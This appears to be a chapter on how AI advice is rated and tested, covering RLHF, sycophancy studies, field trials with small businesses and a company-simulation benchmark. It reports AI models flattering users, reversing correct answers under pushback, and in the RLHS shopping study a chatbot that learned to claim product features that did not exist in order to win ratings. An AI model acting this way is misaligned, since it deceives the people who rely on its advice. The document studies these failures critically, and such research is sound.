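Satisfaction can still matter because clients have to act on advice before it can affect their results. In Gable's data, clients that were more satisfied with the consultant's performance were also more likely to accept the recommendations (a correlation of 0.47). The pump maker's managers will probably ignore the AI adviser's report if they dislike it, however good its recommendation is. If they like the report, they are more likely to build the plant, whether or not the plant is a good idea.

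## Ratings of AI advice by users, experts and models

On the day the pump maker's AI report arrives, the managers who asked for it can rate it, and so can outside experts and other AI models. The managers' rating has the same weaknesses as any client satisfaction score. It may also change the AI, because developers use such ratings to train their models.

### How approval becomes a training signal

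A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same question and choose the one they prefer. From thousands of these choices, the developer trains a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a reply and expresses the prediction as a score, r. The standard formula assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

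P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores.

Suppose users value both quality and agreement, so that a reply's score is its quality plus 0.6 times its agreement with the user. A reply that contradicts the user, with quality 3 and agreement 0, scores 3.0. A weaker reply that agrees, with quality 2 and agreement 2, scores 3.2. Users will prefer the weaker reply only 55% of the time, but training pushes the model towards the higher score, so this slight preference can give the model a strong tendency to agree with users.

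Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes that habit, called sycophancy, as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving them. A sycophantic model may also drop its answer when the user doubts it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models, when asked "are you sure?", changed their answers 46% of the time on average across seven tasks. Another team traced such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.

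*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, when a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, when it changes a wrong answer to a correct one. An evaluator can tell them apart on an exam question. If the AI adviser drops its recommendation because a director of the pump maker objects, nobody will know for years, if ever, whether the change was regressive or progressive.

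On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began removing it because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, says that OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

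OpenAI promised to give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that turns out badly within weeks. But however long users wait, they can't see how they would have done without the advice, and the Nigerian entrepreneurs in McKenzie's study badly misjudged a similar question.

### Do users prefer flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side in personal dilemmas. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps, because a ratio can't be calculated for one of the three data sets, where the human rate is zero. That set consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models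 took the poster's side in 51% of them. For general advice questions, the rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear side.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the approving version were afterwards more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some participants called the approving version "objective" or "fair".

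In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the same replies came from a person. People rated the replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the flattery affected their judgment just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect a client from flattery.

The evidence that people prefer flattery to balanced advice is weaker, because no version of the model was neutral. Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint. It condemned users whatever they had done, so people may have rated it lower for being harsh or for being wrong. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

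Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) made a comparison closer to ordinary use. Each of its 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing up an investment portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary AI model, talk to a more flattering version, or decide without AI.

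The ordinary model was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they used it than when they had no AI. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. So a sycophantic adviser can still be useful if its replies contain facts the user didn't have. The more flattering version brought people together less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

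The two studies are compatible if users like some approval but not an unlimited amount. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much approval as people want. In that case, user ratings won't keep making models more flattering, but they won't remove the existing flattery either.

Users may also learn to discount it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. The pump maker's managers might discount the report's enthusiasm too, if they remember how they phrased the question. A board member who reads only the report can't do this, because it doesn't record which answer the managers wanted.

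### Sycophancy in newer models

The newer figures are fairly encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy over time when they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude, the company's AI model, what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, and Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on invented relationship dilemmas that imitated this pushback. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics.

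That comparison used real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, and the new model had to continue them. This is a hard test, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said before. But it could also exaggerate the improvement, since a new model may fail in different conversations from the old ones. Another Claude model graded the responses. All the conversations concerned personal matters, so the rates for company strategy could be higher or lower.

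*Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that measured rates also change substantially when people ask a question instead of making an assertion. Managers who ask whether to build abroad may therefore get different advice from managers who say they plan to. An evaluator can test for this by submitting the same accounts several times, with the managers leaning towards the plant in some versions and against it in others. If the recommendation follows the leaning, the €50,000 advice is repeating the managers' own opinion.

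### Following advice without benefiting from it

People may like an adviser and follow its advice without being any better off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this for personal advice in a randomised trial with 2,302 people, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, their career or a relationship, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

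Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice reported following it. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Yet their well-being was no better than the control group's (estimated difference −0.02 on the study's scale, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, they had felt slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on their problems.

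People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, and rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale. The same was true in the control group, where the suggestions were about hobbies. Without that group, the difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the advice. Acting on almost any suggestion may lift people's mood, or people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A vendor that surveyed only the clients who acted on its advice could not rule out either explanation.

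The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Someone who changes career may need years to benefit, and well-being was only one possible aim. The hobby conversations also contained some advice, and every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either group would have felt without one. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Still, the result is a reason not to measure value by uptake, which an AI vendor would be tempted to do because uptake is much easier to observe than profit.

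### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the user's rating only after the user has seen the results of the advice. Since waiting for real results is often impractical, an AI model simulates them once the user has consulted the adviser and made a decision. The user then rates the adviser based on both the consultation and the simulated results, and the developer trains the adviser on these ratings. Another AI model can play the user.

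In the main test, a chatbot advised shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Liang and colleagues gave a shopper a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid €1,000 when another suitable television cost €800 would score 0.8.

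The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings from simulated shoppers. Its ratings rose steadily while the shoppers' average score fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. They trained another version on ratings that the simulated shoppers gave after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Then 200 real people each tried one of the two versions.

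| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopper's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a vendor that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among people who used the first version, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had shopped. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, but the differences are large.

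Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation matter less than one might expect, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation. A chatbot that raises the shopper's hopes by misleading them can't change the simulated result, so it gains nothing. They argue that this holds even if the simulator and the chatbot are the same model.

This removes the incentive to deceive, but the adviser will still learn the simulator's errors. In the shop, the simulator only had to check whether a television had 8K resolution. For the pump maker, it would have to predict customers, rivals and exchange rates in a foreign country over five years. If the simulator overestimates how well foreign plants do, training will reward an adviser that sincerely recommends too many of them. Using the same model for both jobs makes this more likely, because the simulator will probably make the same mistakes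 as the adviser. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

Simulated results have two advantages over real ones. Shoppers in this study who bought nothing got no further information, but a simulator could play out the rejected option too. It could also repeat each case hundreds of times, so that the rating depended on the average result rather than one lucky or unlucky run.

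### Experts and models as judges of strategy

Experts who don't work for the client have less reason to favour advice that agrees with the client, but they may not penalise it either. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* had experts compare AI advice on personal problems with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI's advice higher overall. They also rated GPT-4o above its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, so they seem to have noticed GPT-4o's flattery without lowering their other ratings because of it.

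Evidence on business strategy comes mostly from start-ups. Csaszar and colleagues worked with an accelerator, a programme that supports young companies, to compare business plans written by an AI model with plans by entrepreneurs seeking venture capital. In a second study, they compared a model's evaluations of plans from a start-up competition with investors' evaluations. They conclude that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as these entrepreneurs and investors. Investors are a better standard of comparison than most because they have a financial reason to judge carefully. But their ratings are still predictions, and both the investors and the model could turn out to be wrong about how the companies perform.

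The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* describes a study in which Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste gave AI models pairs of business plans from the same industry and asked which was more likely to succeed. The plans came from two sets, one of 60 AI-written plans and one of 60 competition entries.

Single evaluations by the models were unreliable. The researchers presented each pair of plans in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same plan. Choosing at random would give 50% consistency, and always choosing the first plan would give 0%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 80.9% with the best instructions, but GPT-3.5 reached only 29.9% in one test. Because that is below 50%, GPT-3.5 was often choosing by position. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. The check is still worth running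 on any AI judge because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Combining many evaluations worked much better. Doshi and colleagues pooled judgments from different models given different instructions and roles, such as founder or investor. The pooled scores correlated at about 0.67 with human experts' scores in both sets. The AI's top-rated plan matched the experts' in five of ten industries in the first set and four of ten in the second. With an average of six plans per industry, random choice would match in one or two.

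Adding more evaluations helped more than adding variety. Averaging has a limit, though, if the evaluations share errors. If each one has error variance σ² and any two errors correlate at ρ, the average of k evaluations has error variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the errors in different evaluations have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, averaging even a million evaluations leaves 30% of the variance of a single one. A vendor with a thousand AI judges may therefore have little more information than one with twenty.

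### Agreement and shared error

A correlation of 0.67 with experts does not reveal how well the AI predicts results. That depends partly on how well the experts predict them, and partly on whether the AI agrees with the experts when they are right or when they are wrong. Let a be the correlation between the AI's ratings and the experts', and b the correlation between the experts' ratings and results. The correlation between the AI's ratings and results can lie anywhere in the range

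ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a is 0.67 and b is 0.3, the range runs from −0.51 to 0.91. The midpoint, 0.20, applies if the AI's judgments contain no useful information beyond what they share with the experts' judgments. The AI could also be a better judge than the experts, in which case scoring it by its agreement with them would underrate it.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict how AI advice would affect people's decisions in their experiment. About 82% predicted that it would push people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought them closer together. Senior researchers erred about as often as junior ones. An AI judge scored on its agreement with these experts would have scored well by making the same wrong prediction.

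In business strategy, fashion is a likely source of shared error. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) describes the simulations that Fortune reported, which tested models on seven strategic tensions. The models' answers mostly favoured making a distinctive product over competing as a commodity, using technology to help workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term strategies, largely regardless of the company's situation. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, which summarises the article, detailed descriptions of the company only modestly reduced the bias. Fortune quotes the researchers comparing the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant".

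If fashionable advice is to make a distinctive product, and this suits 70% of firms, an adviser that always recommends it will be right 70% of the time. But the adviser can't help a firm find out whether it belongs to the other 30%. Experts and AI judges that learned from the same business literature may still rate this adviser highly.

An evaluator could catch the problem by changing the facts enough that the right answer should change. For example, the evaluator could give the adviser two versions of the pump maker's accounts, one in which the firm can easily afford the plant and one in which a single bad year abroad would bankrupt it. If the adviser recommends the plant in both cases and gives the same reasons, the recommendation doesn't depend on the firm's finances, regardless of how experts rate the writing.

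### Grading with a rubric

A rubric, a list of specific requirements for an answer, can make judges more consistent. For the pump maker's report, the rubric might require a comparison of the plant with a local distributor, the date of the cost figures, and the chance of success below which the firm should stay at home. With the profits assumed earlier (€26 million for a success, €15 million for a failure and €20 million for staying at home), that chance is 5/11, or about 45%. A judge can check each requirement without deciding whether the whole strategy is good.

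Luettgau and colleagues used this approach to screen their chatbot's advice for harm. Licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote the rubrics and graded examples, and the researchers trained a small AI model to imitate the grades. On a five-level scale from harmless to severely harmful, the model chose the right level 70% of the time. With the middle level left out, it correctly separated safe from harmful advice 96% of the time. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy grader agreed well with people on whether a reply clearly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, but not on whether a reply implied approval or was neutral.

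This suggests that AI graders are better at spotting clear faults than at ranking competent reports, though neither study graded strategy. Most consulting reports are competent, and clients want to know which of two competent recommendations to follow. Researchers also need to check AI ratings against human ones. Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants rate some of their conversations and found strong agreement with the AI's ratings, but *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites the concern that sycophancy researchers typically use AI judges without this check.

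Rubrics also give credit only for the points on their list. The pump maker's managers may care most about a risk that nobody thought to include, such as a key engineer who refuses to move abroad. And a vendor that knows the list can instruct its model to cover every point. The report will then contain the chance of breaking even and a date for the cost figures, but the vendor has no particular reason to make sure the figures are right.

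### Grading the reasoning instead of the result

Evaluators can grade an adviser's reasoning instead of waiting for results, which come late and depend heavily on luck. They can immediately check whether the adviser considered all the serious options, supported its claims with sound evidence and stated its assumptions. This also works for advice that the client rejects and for advice to do nothing. Grading before the outcome is known prevents outcome bias.

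If grading happens after the result is known, the evaluator should hide the result from the graders. AI assistance may also help protect against outcome bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested AI advice with 3,793 adults in Britain and the US, using scenarios for four biases, including outcome bias. It found that AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on the bias and the AI's design.

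Clients can also challenge advice when its reasoning is stated. Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play devil's advocate against a business school's plan to spend a $1 billion gift on becoming a centre for technology and entrepreneurship. It produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built on current trends could soon be out of date. The researchers argue that a model, unlike an employee, has no social inhibitions about contradicting a chief executive. The evidence on sycophancy suggests that this is only partly true, because a model that criticises a plan when asked may not volunteer the same objections to a user who seems attached to it.

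The main objection to grading reasoning is that reasoning can look good and still lead to bad results. Language models can produce orderly options and stated assumptions for almost any conclusion. A thorough report from human consultants was at least a sign that somebody had spent weeks on the problem, but an AI model can write an equally thorough one in minutes. The reasons it states may also not be what led it to the recommendation. The pump maker's report could list every option and still rest on production costs that are two years out of date.

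The studies of strategy above don't show whether better grades predict better results. Doshi and colleagues compared the AI's judgments with experts' judgments, and Csaszar and colleagues used investors' evaluations. A tournament on Kickstarter projects compared predictions with real results, but it tested forecasts, not the quality of the reasoning behind them. The word-game experiments came closer to testing whether grades predict results, and in them the number of suggestions had no relation to how much the advice helped. But a 60-second word game is very different from corporate strategy, and counting suggestions is a crude way to grade reasoning.

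An evaluator could test directly whether grades predict results by grading a large set of strategy reports on the day of delivery, sealing the grades, and comparing them with the clients' results several years later. If the true correlation were 0.2, the evaluator would need about 194 reports for an 80% chance of detecting it, far fewer than a trial of the advice itself would need. But a positive correlation would be hard to interpret. Well-run firms probably supply better data and ask better questions, so they would get better-reasoned reports and also earn higher profits, even if the reports made no difference. To rule this out, the evaluator could obtain two reports for each firm, have experts grade both, and randomly choose which one the firm receives.

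## Field experiments with AI advice

Unlike ratings, a randomised trial can show whether AI advice makes a firm more money, at least over a few months. In the most detailed trial so far, run in Kenya in 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues offered an adviser built on GPT-4 to a random half of 640 small business owners (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%, while the rest did nearly 10% worse.

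### A business adviser on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or worked in information technology. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 to $340, excluding the top and bottom 5%.

The 322 owners in the AI group could send the adviser unlimited questions over WhatsApp. The researchers instructed the model to reply with three to five practical suggestions suited to an owner with little money, and the owner could type the number of a suggestion to learn more. The other 318 owners, the control group, got links to standard business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, so they served as a placebo. Because both groups received some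 help and regular reminders, the AI group had little more reason than the control group to report good results just to please the researchers.

The seven surveys ran from May to November 2023, but owners got the adviser only after the third. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, the team then tracked results for about two and a half months. Of the 640 owners, 622 completed all four later surveys.

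Each survey asked for revenue and profit over the past week and the past month. These figures are noisy, so the researchers combined the four into an index:

index = ¼ Σ (x_k − m_k) / s_k

Here x_k is one of the owner's four figures, and m_k and s_k are the control group's mean and standard deviation for that figure in the later surveys. The researchers capped the top 1% of values, pooled the four later surveys and adjusted for each owner's earlier performance. They had also registered a plan to split the owners at the median of the same index, measured before anyone could use the adviser.

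The table gives the working paper's estimates. Each p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero.

| Owners | Effect on the index, standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 |
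| Difference between the two halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.013 |

### How much the estimates can bear

The average result is compatible with a useful adviser. In the control group, monthly profit in the later surveys averaged about 25,700 shillings, with a standard deviation of 27,900. If monthly profit moved in line with the index, the interval for all owners runs from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 17%. That interval includes McKenzie's pooled estimate of a 5% to 10% gain from ordinary business training.

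The trial had 640 owners, but it would have needed about 7,500 for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gain. Such a gain would be worth only about $8 a month to the average owner, but Columbia Business School puts the cost of providing the adviser, once developed, at a few dollars per participant. The adviser could easily be worth its cost without the trial detecting a gain.

A before-and-after comparison of profits would have made the adviser look much more effective. Monthly profit rose 37% among owners with the adviser, but it also rose 28% in the control group. Educate!, which runs business bootcamps for young people, reports that incomes were 62% higher after its bootcamp than before among participants who also received coaching and support on its AI platform. Without a control group, it's impossible to tell how much of that increase came from the AI coach, the bootcamp, or the growth one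 would expect in a young business.

The difference in effect between the two halves is harder to establish than the average effect, because each half's effect is estimated from only half the owners. That doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again, so the standard error of the difference is about twice that of the average effect. In Kenya, the standard errors were roughly 0.11 for the difference and 0.06 for the average effect.

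The difference by past performance still looks real. The researchers had registered three such comparisons, and the other two, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, showed no clear difference. Correcting for all three tests raises the p-value for past performance from 0.01 to 0.03, according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues. The results are weaker when the researchers put the index on a scale similar to a logarithm, but they argue that this scale gives too much weight to revenues and profits near zero.

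The loss in the lower half is better established than the gain in the upper half. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited". The size of the loss is less clear. On the same assumption as before, 0.09 standard deviations is about 2,500 shillings a month, or 10% of the average owner's profit. Owners in the lower half presumably earned less than average, so the loss may have been a larger share of their own profit than the published "nearly 10%". The estimated gain in the upper half was about 5,300 shillings, about twice the loss in the lower half.

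It is also unclear how much the control group was using AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says that 80% of the owners had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool. But the appendix reports that 36% of owners, and 38% of the control group, used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. If the appendix is right, the trial partly compared one AI adviser with another, which would shrink any measured effect.

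### Similar questions, different choices

The researchers had every message, so they could check where the two halves diverged. Over 85% of the owners offered the adviser used it at least once. The table combines their messages with the changes owners later reported making to their businesses.

| | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent: average (median) | 18.7 (9) | 15.5 (8) |
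| Suggestions received: average (median) | 22.3 (15) | 26.7 (15) |
| Words per answer | 168 | 166 |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, control group | 41% | 55% |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, with the adviser | 53% | 50% |

The content of the messages was similar too. The researchers trained a program on most of the owners' questions and had it predict which half each remaining owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always choosing the larger half. It did no better with the adviser's answers. The 49% result rules out large differences in the questions, but its interval runs from 42% to 58%, so subtle differences could remain.

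Otis and colleagues conclude that owners in the upper and lower halves received similar advice but chose to act on different parts of it. Owners in the upper half who had the adviser were about ten percentage points more likely than their control group to mention the AI when describing their changes. They also used about 20% more words that few other owners used, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests their changes were more specific. One owner started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. In the lower half, the adviser made owners about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising, which cost money immediately and may not bring in enough new business.

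Two conversations in the appendix illustrate the idea. A milk seller from the lower half asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products from the adviser's list. The adviser then suggested steps that began with asking customers what they wanted and included a small trial of each product, but the seller asked for more about finding suppliers. The seller later wrote that suppliers were unreliable and customers didn't like the new products. A fast food owner from the upper half objected to the adviser's first suggestions, saying that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that the customers were not rich. The adviser then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The conversations don't show how either business did afterwards, and the milk seller may have asked customers without telling the adviser.

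The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the split itself, because the trial randomly assigned the adviser but not which suggestions owners chose. Discounts and advertising also can't be bad for everyone, since the more successful owners in the control group mentioned them more often than the less successful ones did. With the adviser, the less successful owners only caught up in how often they mentioned them. These tactics may suit businesses with healthy margins and hurt those without, but the researchers did not test this.

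Better judgment is also only one possible difference between the upper and lower halves. The index measures revenue and profit in shillings, so "high performers" are owners whose businesses took in more money. They may have had more cash to carry out a good suggestion or survive a bad one.

Otis and colleagues have also changed their explanation for the losses. In a February 2024 draft, they attributed the losses to the questions, because low performers seemed to have asked for help with harder tasks. In later versions, they found no meaningful difference in the questions. A new trial could test the current explanation, that low performers chose poorly among the AI's suggestions, by giving some owners the adviser alone and others the adviser plus a human coach who helps them choose. If the explanation is right, the coach should prevent most of the losses.

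In Kenya, stronger firms gained more from AI advice, whereas weaker firms often gained more from human consulting. But the consultants in India stayed for months to help. The AI advice in Kenya was based only on what owners typed, and they had to sort through about two dozen suggestions on their own, which was harder for those who were struggling.

### Learning where to use AI

A later experiment reported much larger gains, but it tested information about using AI, not advice from AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while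 the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

During the ten-week programme, one startup used AI to sort jobs, check that they met regulations and set bid prices. It went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring technical staff. Overall, the firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour did not change.

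The revenue figure is a poor guide to how much the typical startup gained, because the gains were largest in the top tenth. Suppose that 90 of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $50,000 each. If those ten each increase their revenue to about $103,000 and the rest don't change, total revenue is 1.9 times as high, even though nine in ten firms gained nothing. Because the total depends so heavily on a few firms, an estimate can also change considerably from one sample to the next.

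Because both groups had the same AI tools, the experiment can't show what the tools themselves were worth. It is closer to a trial of human advice about AI, since people supplied the examples. Some treated firms may have asked a model for strategic advice, but their extra revenue could just as well have come from automating paperwork. Marsheck, in *AI for social good*, reports that a Czech programme that trained small and medium-sized firms to use AI raised their profits. This is likewise evidence for the value of the training rather than of the tools.

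Marsheck also describes a trial closer to AI advice. On a Chinese e-commerce site, an AI tool chose training materials for new sellers based on their latest sales data. Sellers who got these materials earned more than sellers who were offered no training. No group received the same materials in a fixed order, so the trial doesn't show how much the tailoring added.

### Trials under way

Several other teams are testing AI advisers on small businesses. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes an AI mentor that helps owners in Kampala understand their customers and increase demand. Cirera and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, will compare an AI assistant with ordinary business software. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative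 AI on the Self-Employed*, are testing an AI assistant that people in Tanzania reach by telephone. None of the three study registrations includes results yet.

| | Uganda | Indonesia | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 332 owners | 600 unregistered firms | 3,000 people, of whom 1,757 agreed to a follow-up call |
| Groups | AI mentor; control | AI; software; both; control | AI; recorded lessons; both; control |
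| Access to AI | one year | about 14 months | about seven months |
| Sales, profit or income | main outcome | secondary outcome | exploratory outcome |
| Planned end of study | December 2027 | July 2027 | December 2026 |

These trials may also miss modest gains. With 166 owners in each group, the Ugandan trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, before any adjustment for earlier performance. That is larger than the estimated gain among Kenya's high performers. The Tanzanian researchers expect to detect about 0.23. The Indonesian registration leaves this figure blank, but 150 firms per group implies about 0.32. The treated firms in Indonesia also receive messages about registering their business and how they compare with others, so any effect may not come from the AI alone.

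A French team plans a much larger trial, with a follow-up of 12 to 18 months, in *Can AI Mentoring Build Durable Skills?* (Balmaceda, Åstebro and colleagues, 2026). About 90,000 job seekers would take online courses, most of them with one of two AI mentors. One mentor picks the most relevant way of looking at a problem, and the other presents several and lets the learner choose. The researchers predict that the first will produce faster gains that fade after the course, and the second slower gains that last. If they are right, a test at the end of the course would favour the first mentor even though the second is better for lasting skills. The trial will also track whether participants later start a business, but because they are job seekers, it won't measure the value of advice to an existing firm.

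### Short trials and slow decisions

The Kenyan trial lasted two and a half months, which suited some kinds of advice better than others. A price cut reduces revenue per sale immediately but may take longer to attract customers, so some of the losses in the lower half might have reversed later, or grown if owners ran out of cash. For the pump maker, ten weeks would barely be enough to choose a site for the foreign plant. A trial that ended then would record the cost of the report and perhaps some travel, whether or not the plant was a good idea.

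Some of the Kenyan owners asked strategic questions. New business ideas were the most common topic, making up about 20% of messages. But many of these owners could try a new product for a few days without anyone's approval and drop it if it didn't sell. A large firm has a finance department and a board to reject poor suggestions, which might protect it from the losses seen in Kenya, but they can also block good ones. The results for the top half of a group of young Kenyan businesses are also a poor guide to how a manufacturer with 400 employees would fare.

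The study also used an early model, GPT-4. The researchers instructed it to learn about the owner's business before making suggestions, but in both of the conversations described above, its first reply was a list of suggestions. Current models are much more capable, and a vendor can connect them to a firm's accounts. An adviser that knew the milk seller's margins and asked why customers disliked the yogurt might have done less harm. But better models could also make poor advice more persuasive, and we can't tell from the Kenyan data which effect would be larger.

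## Tests in simulated companies

Evaluators don't have to wait years for results from a simulated company. A computer can run five years of the pump maker's business, then return to the day of the board's decision and run the counterfactual, the same five years without the foreign plant. If exchange rates, customers and rivals follow the same rules and the same random events occur in both runs, any difference in simulated profit comes from the plant.

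Reusing the same luck also makes small effects easier to detect. If the results with and without the plant each have variance σ² across runs, and correlate at ρ, their difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

The correlation ρ is zero in a trial of separate firms, but it might be 0.95 between two simulated runs with the same booms and slumps. That would cut the required sample size by a factor of 20. Detecting a 3.6% productivity gain would then take about 150 pairs of runs, compared with about 3,000 firms per group in a trial.

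### CEO-Bench

In June 2026, researchers at Princeton University released CEO-Bench, a test in which an AI model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It works by writing code and can search a database of the company's records. Its score is the cash left at the end, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero.

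The model can't see what customers want. Each simulated customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. The model has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. Customers also react slowly. The simulator updates each customer's satisfaction S every day by the rule

S(today) = λ S(yesterday) + (1 − λ)(Q − R)

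where Q is the quality the customer experiences, R is the quality the customer expects at that price, and λ sets how slowly opinions change. Suppose λ is 0.9, and a customer with a satisfaction of 10 suffers a cut in quality that makes Q − R equal to −10. Satisfaction falls to 8 the next day and takes a week to drop below zero. Dissatisfied customers then damage the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers. A manager who cuts quality therefore saves money at once and pays for it weeks later.

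The June results covered 14 models, with three runs each. Three models finished their best run with more than the starting $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. A simple rule that uses no language model made $15.76 million. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use.

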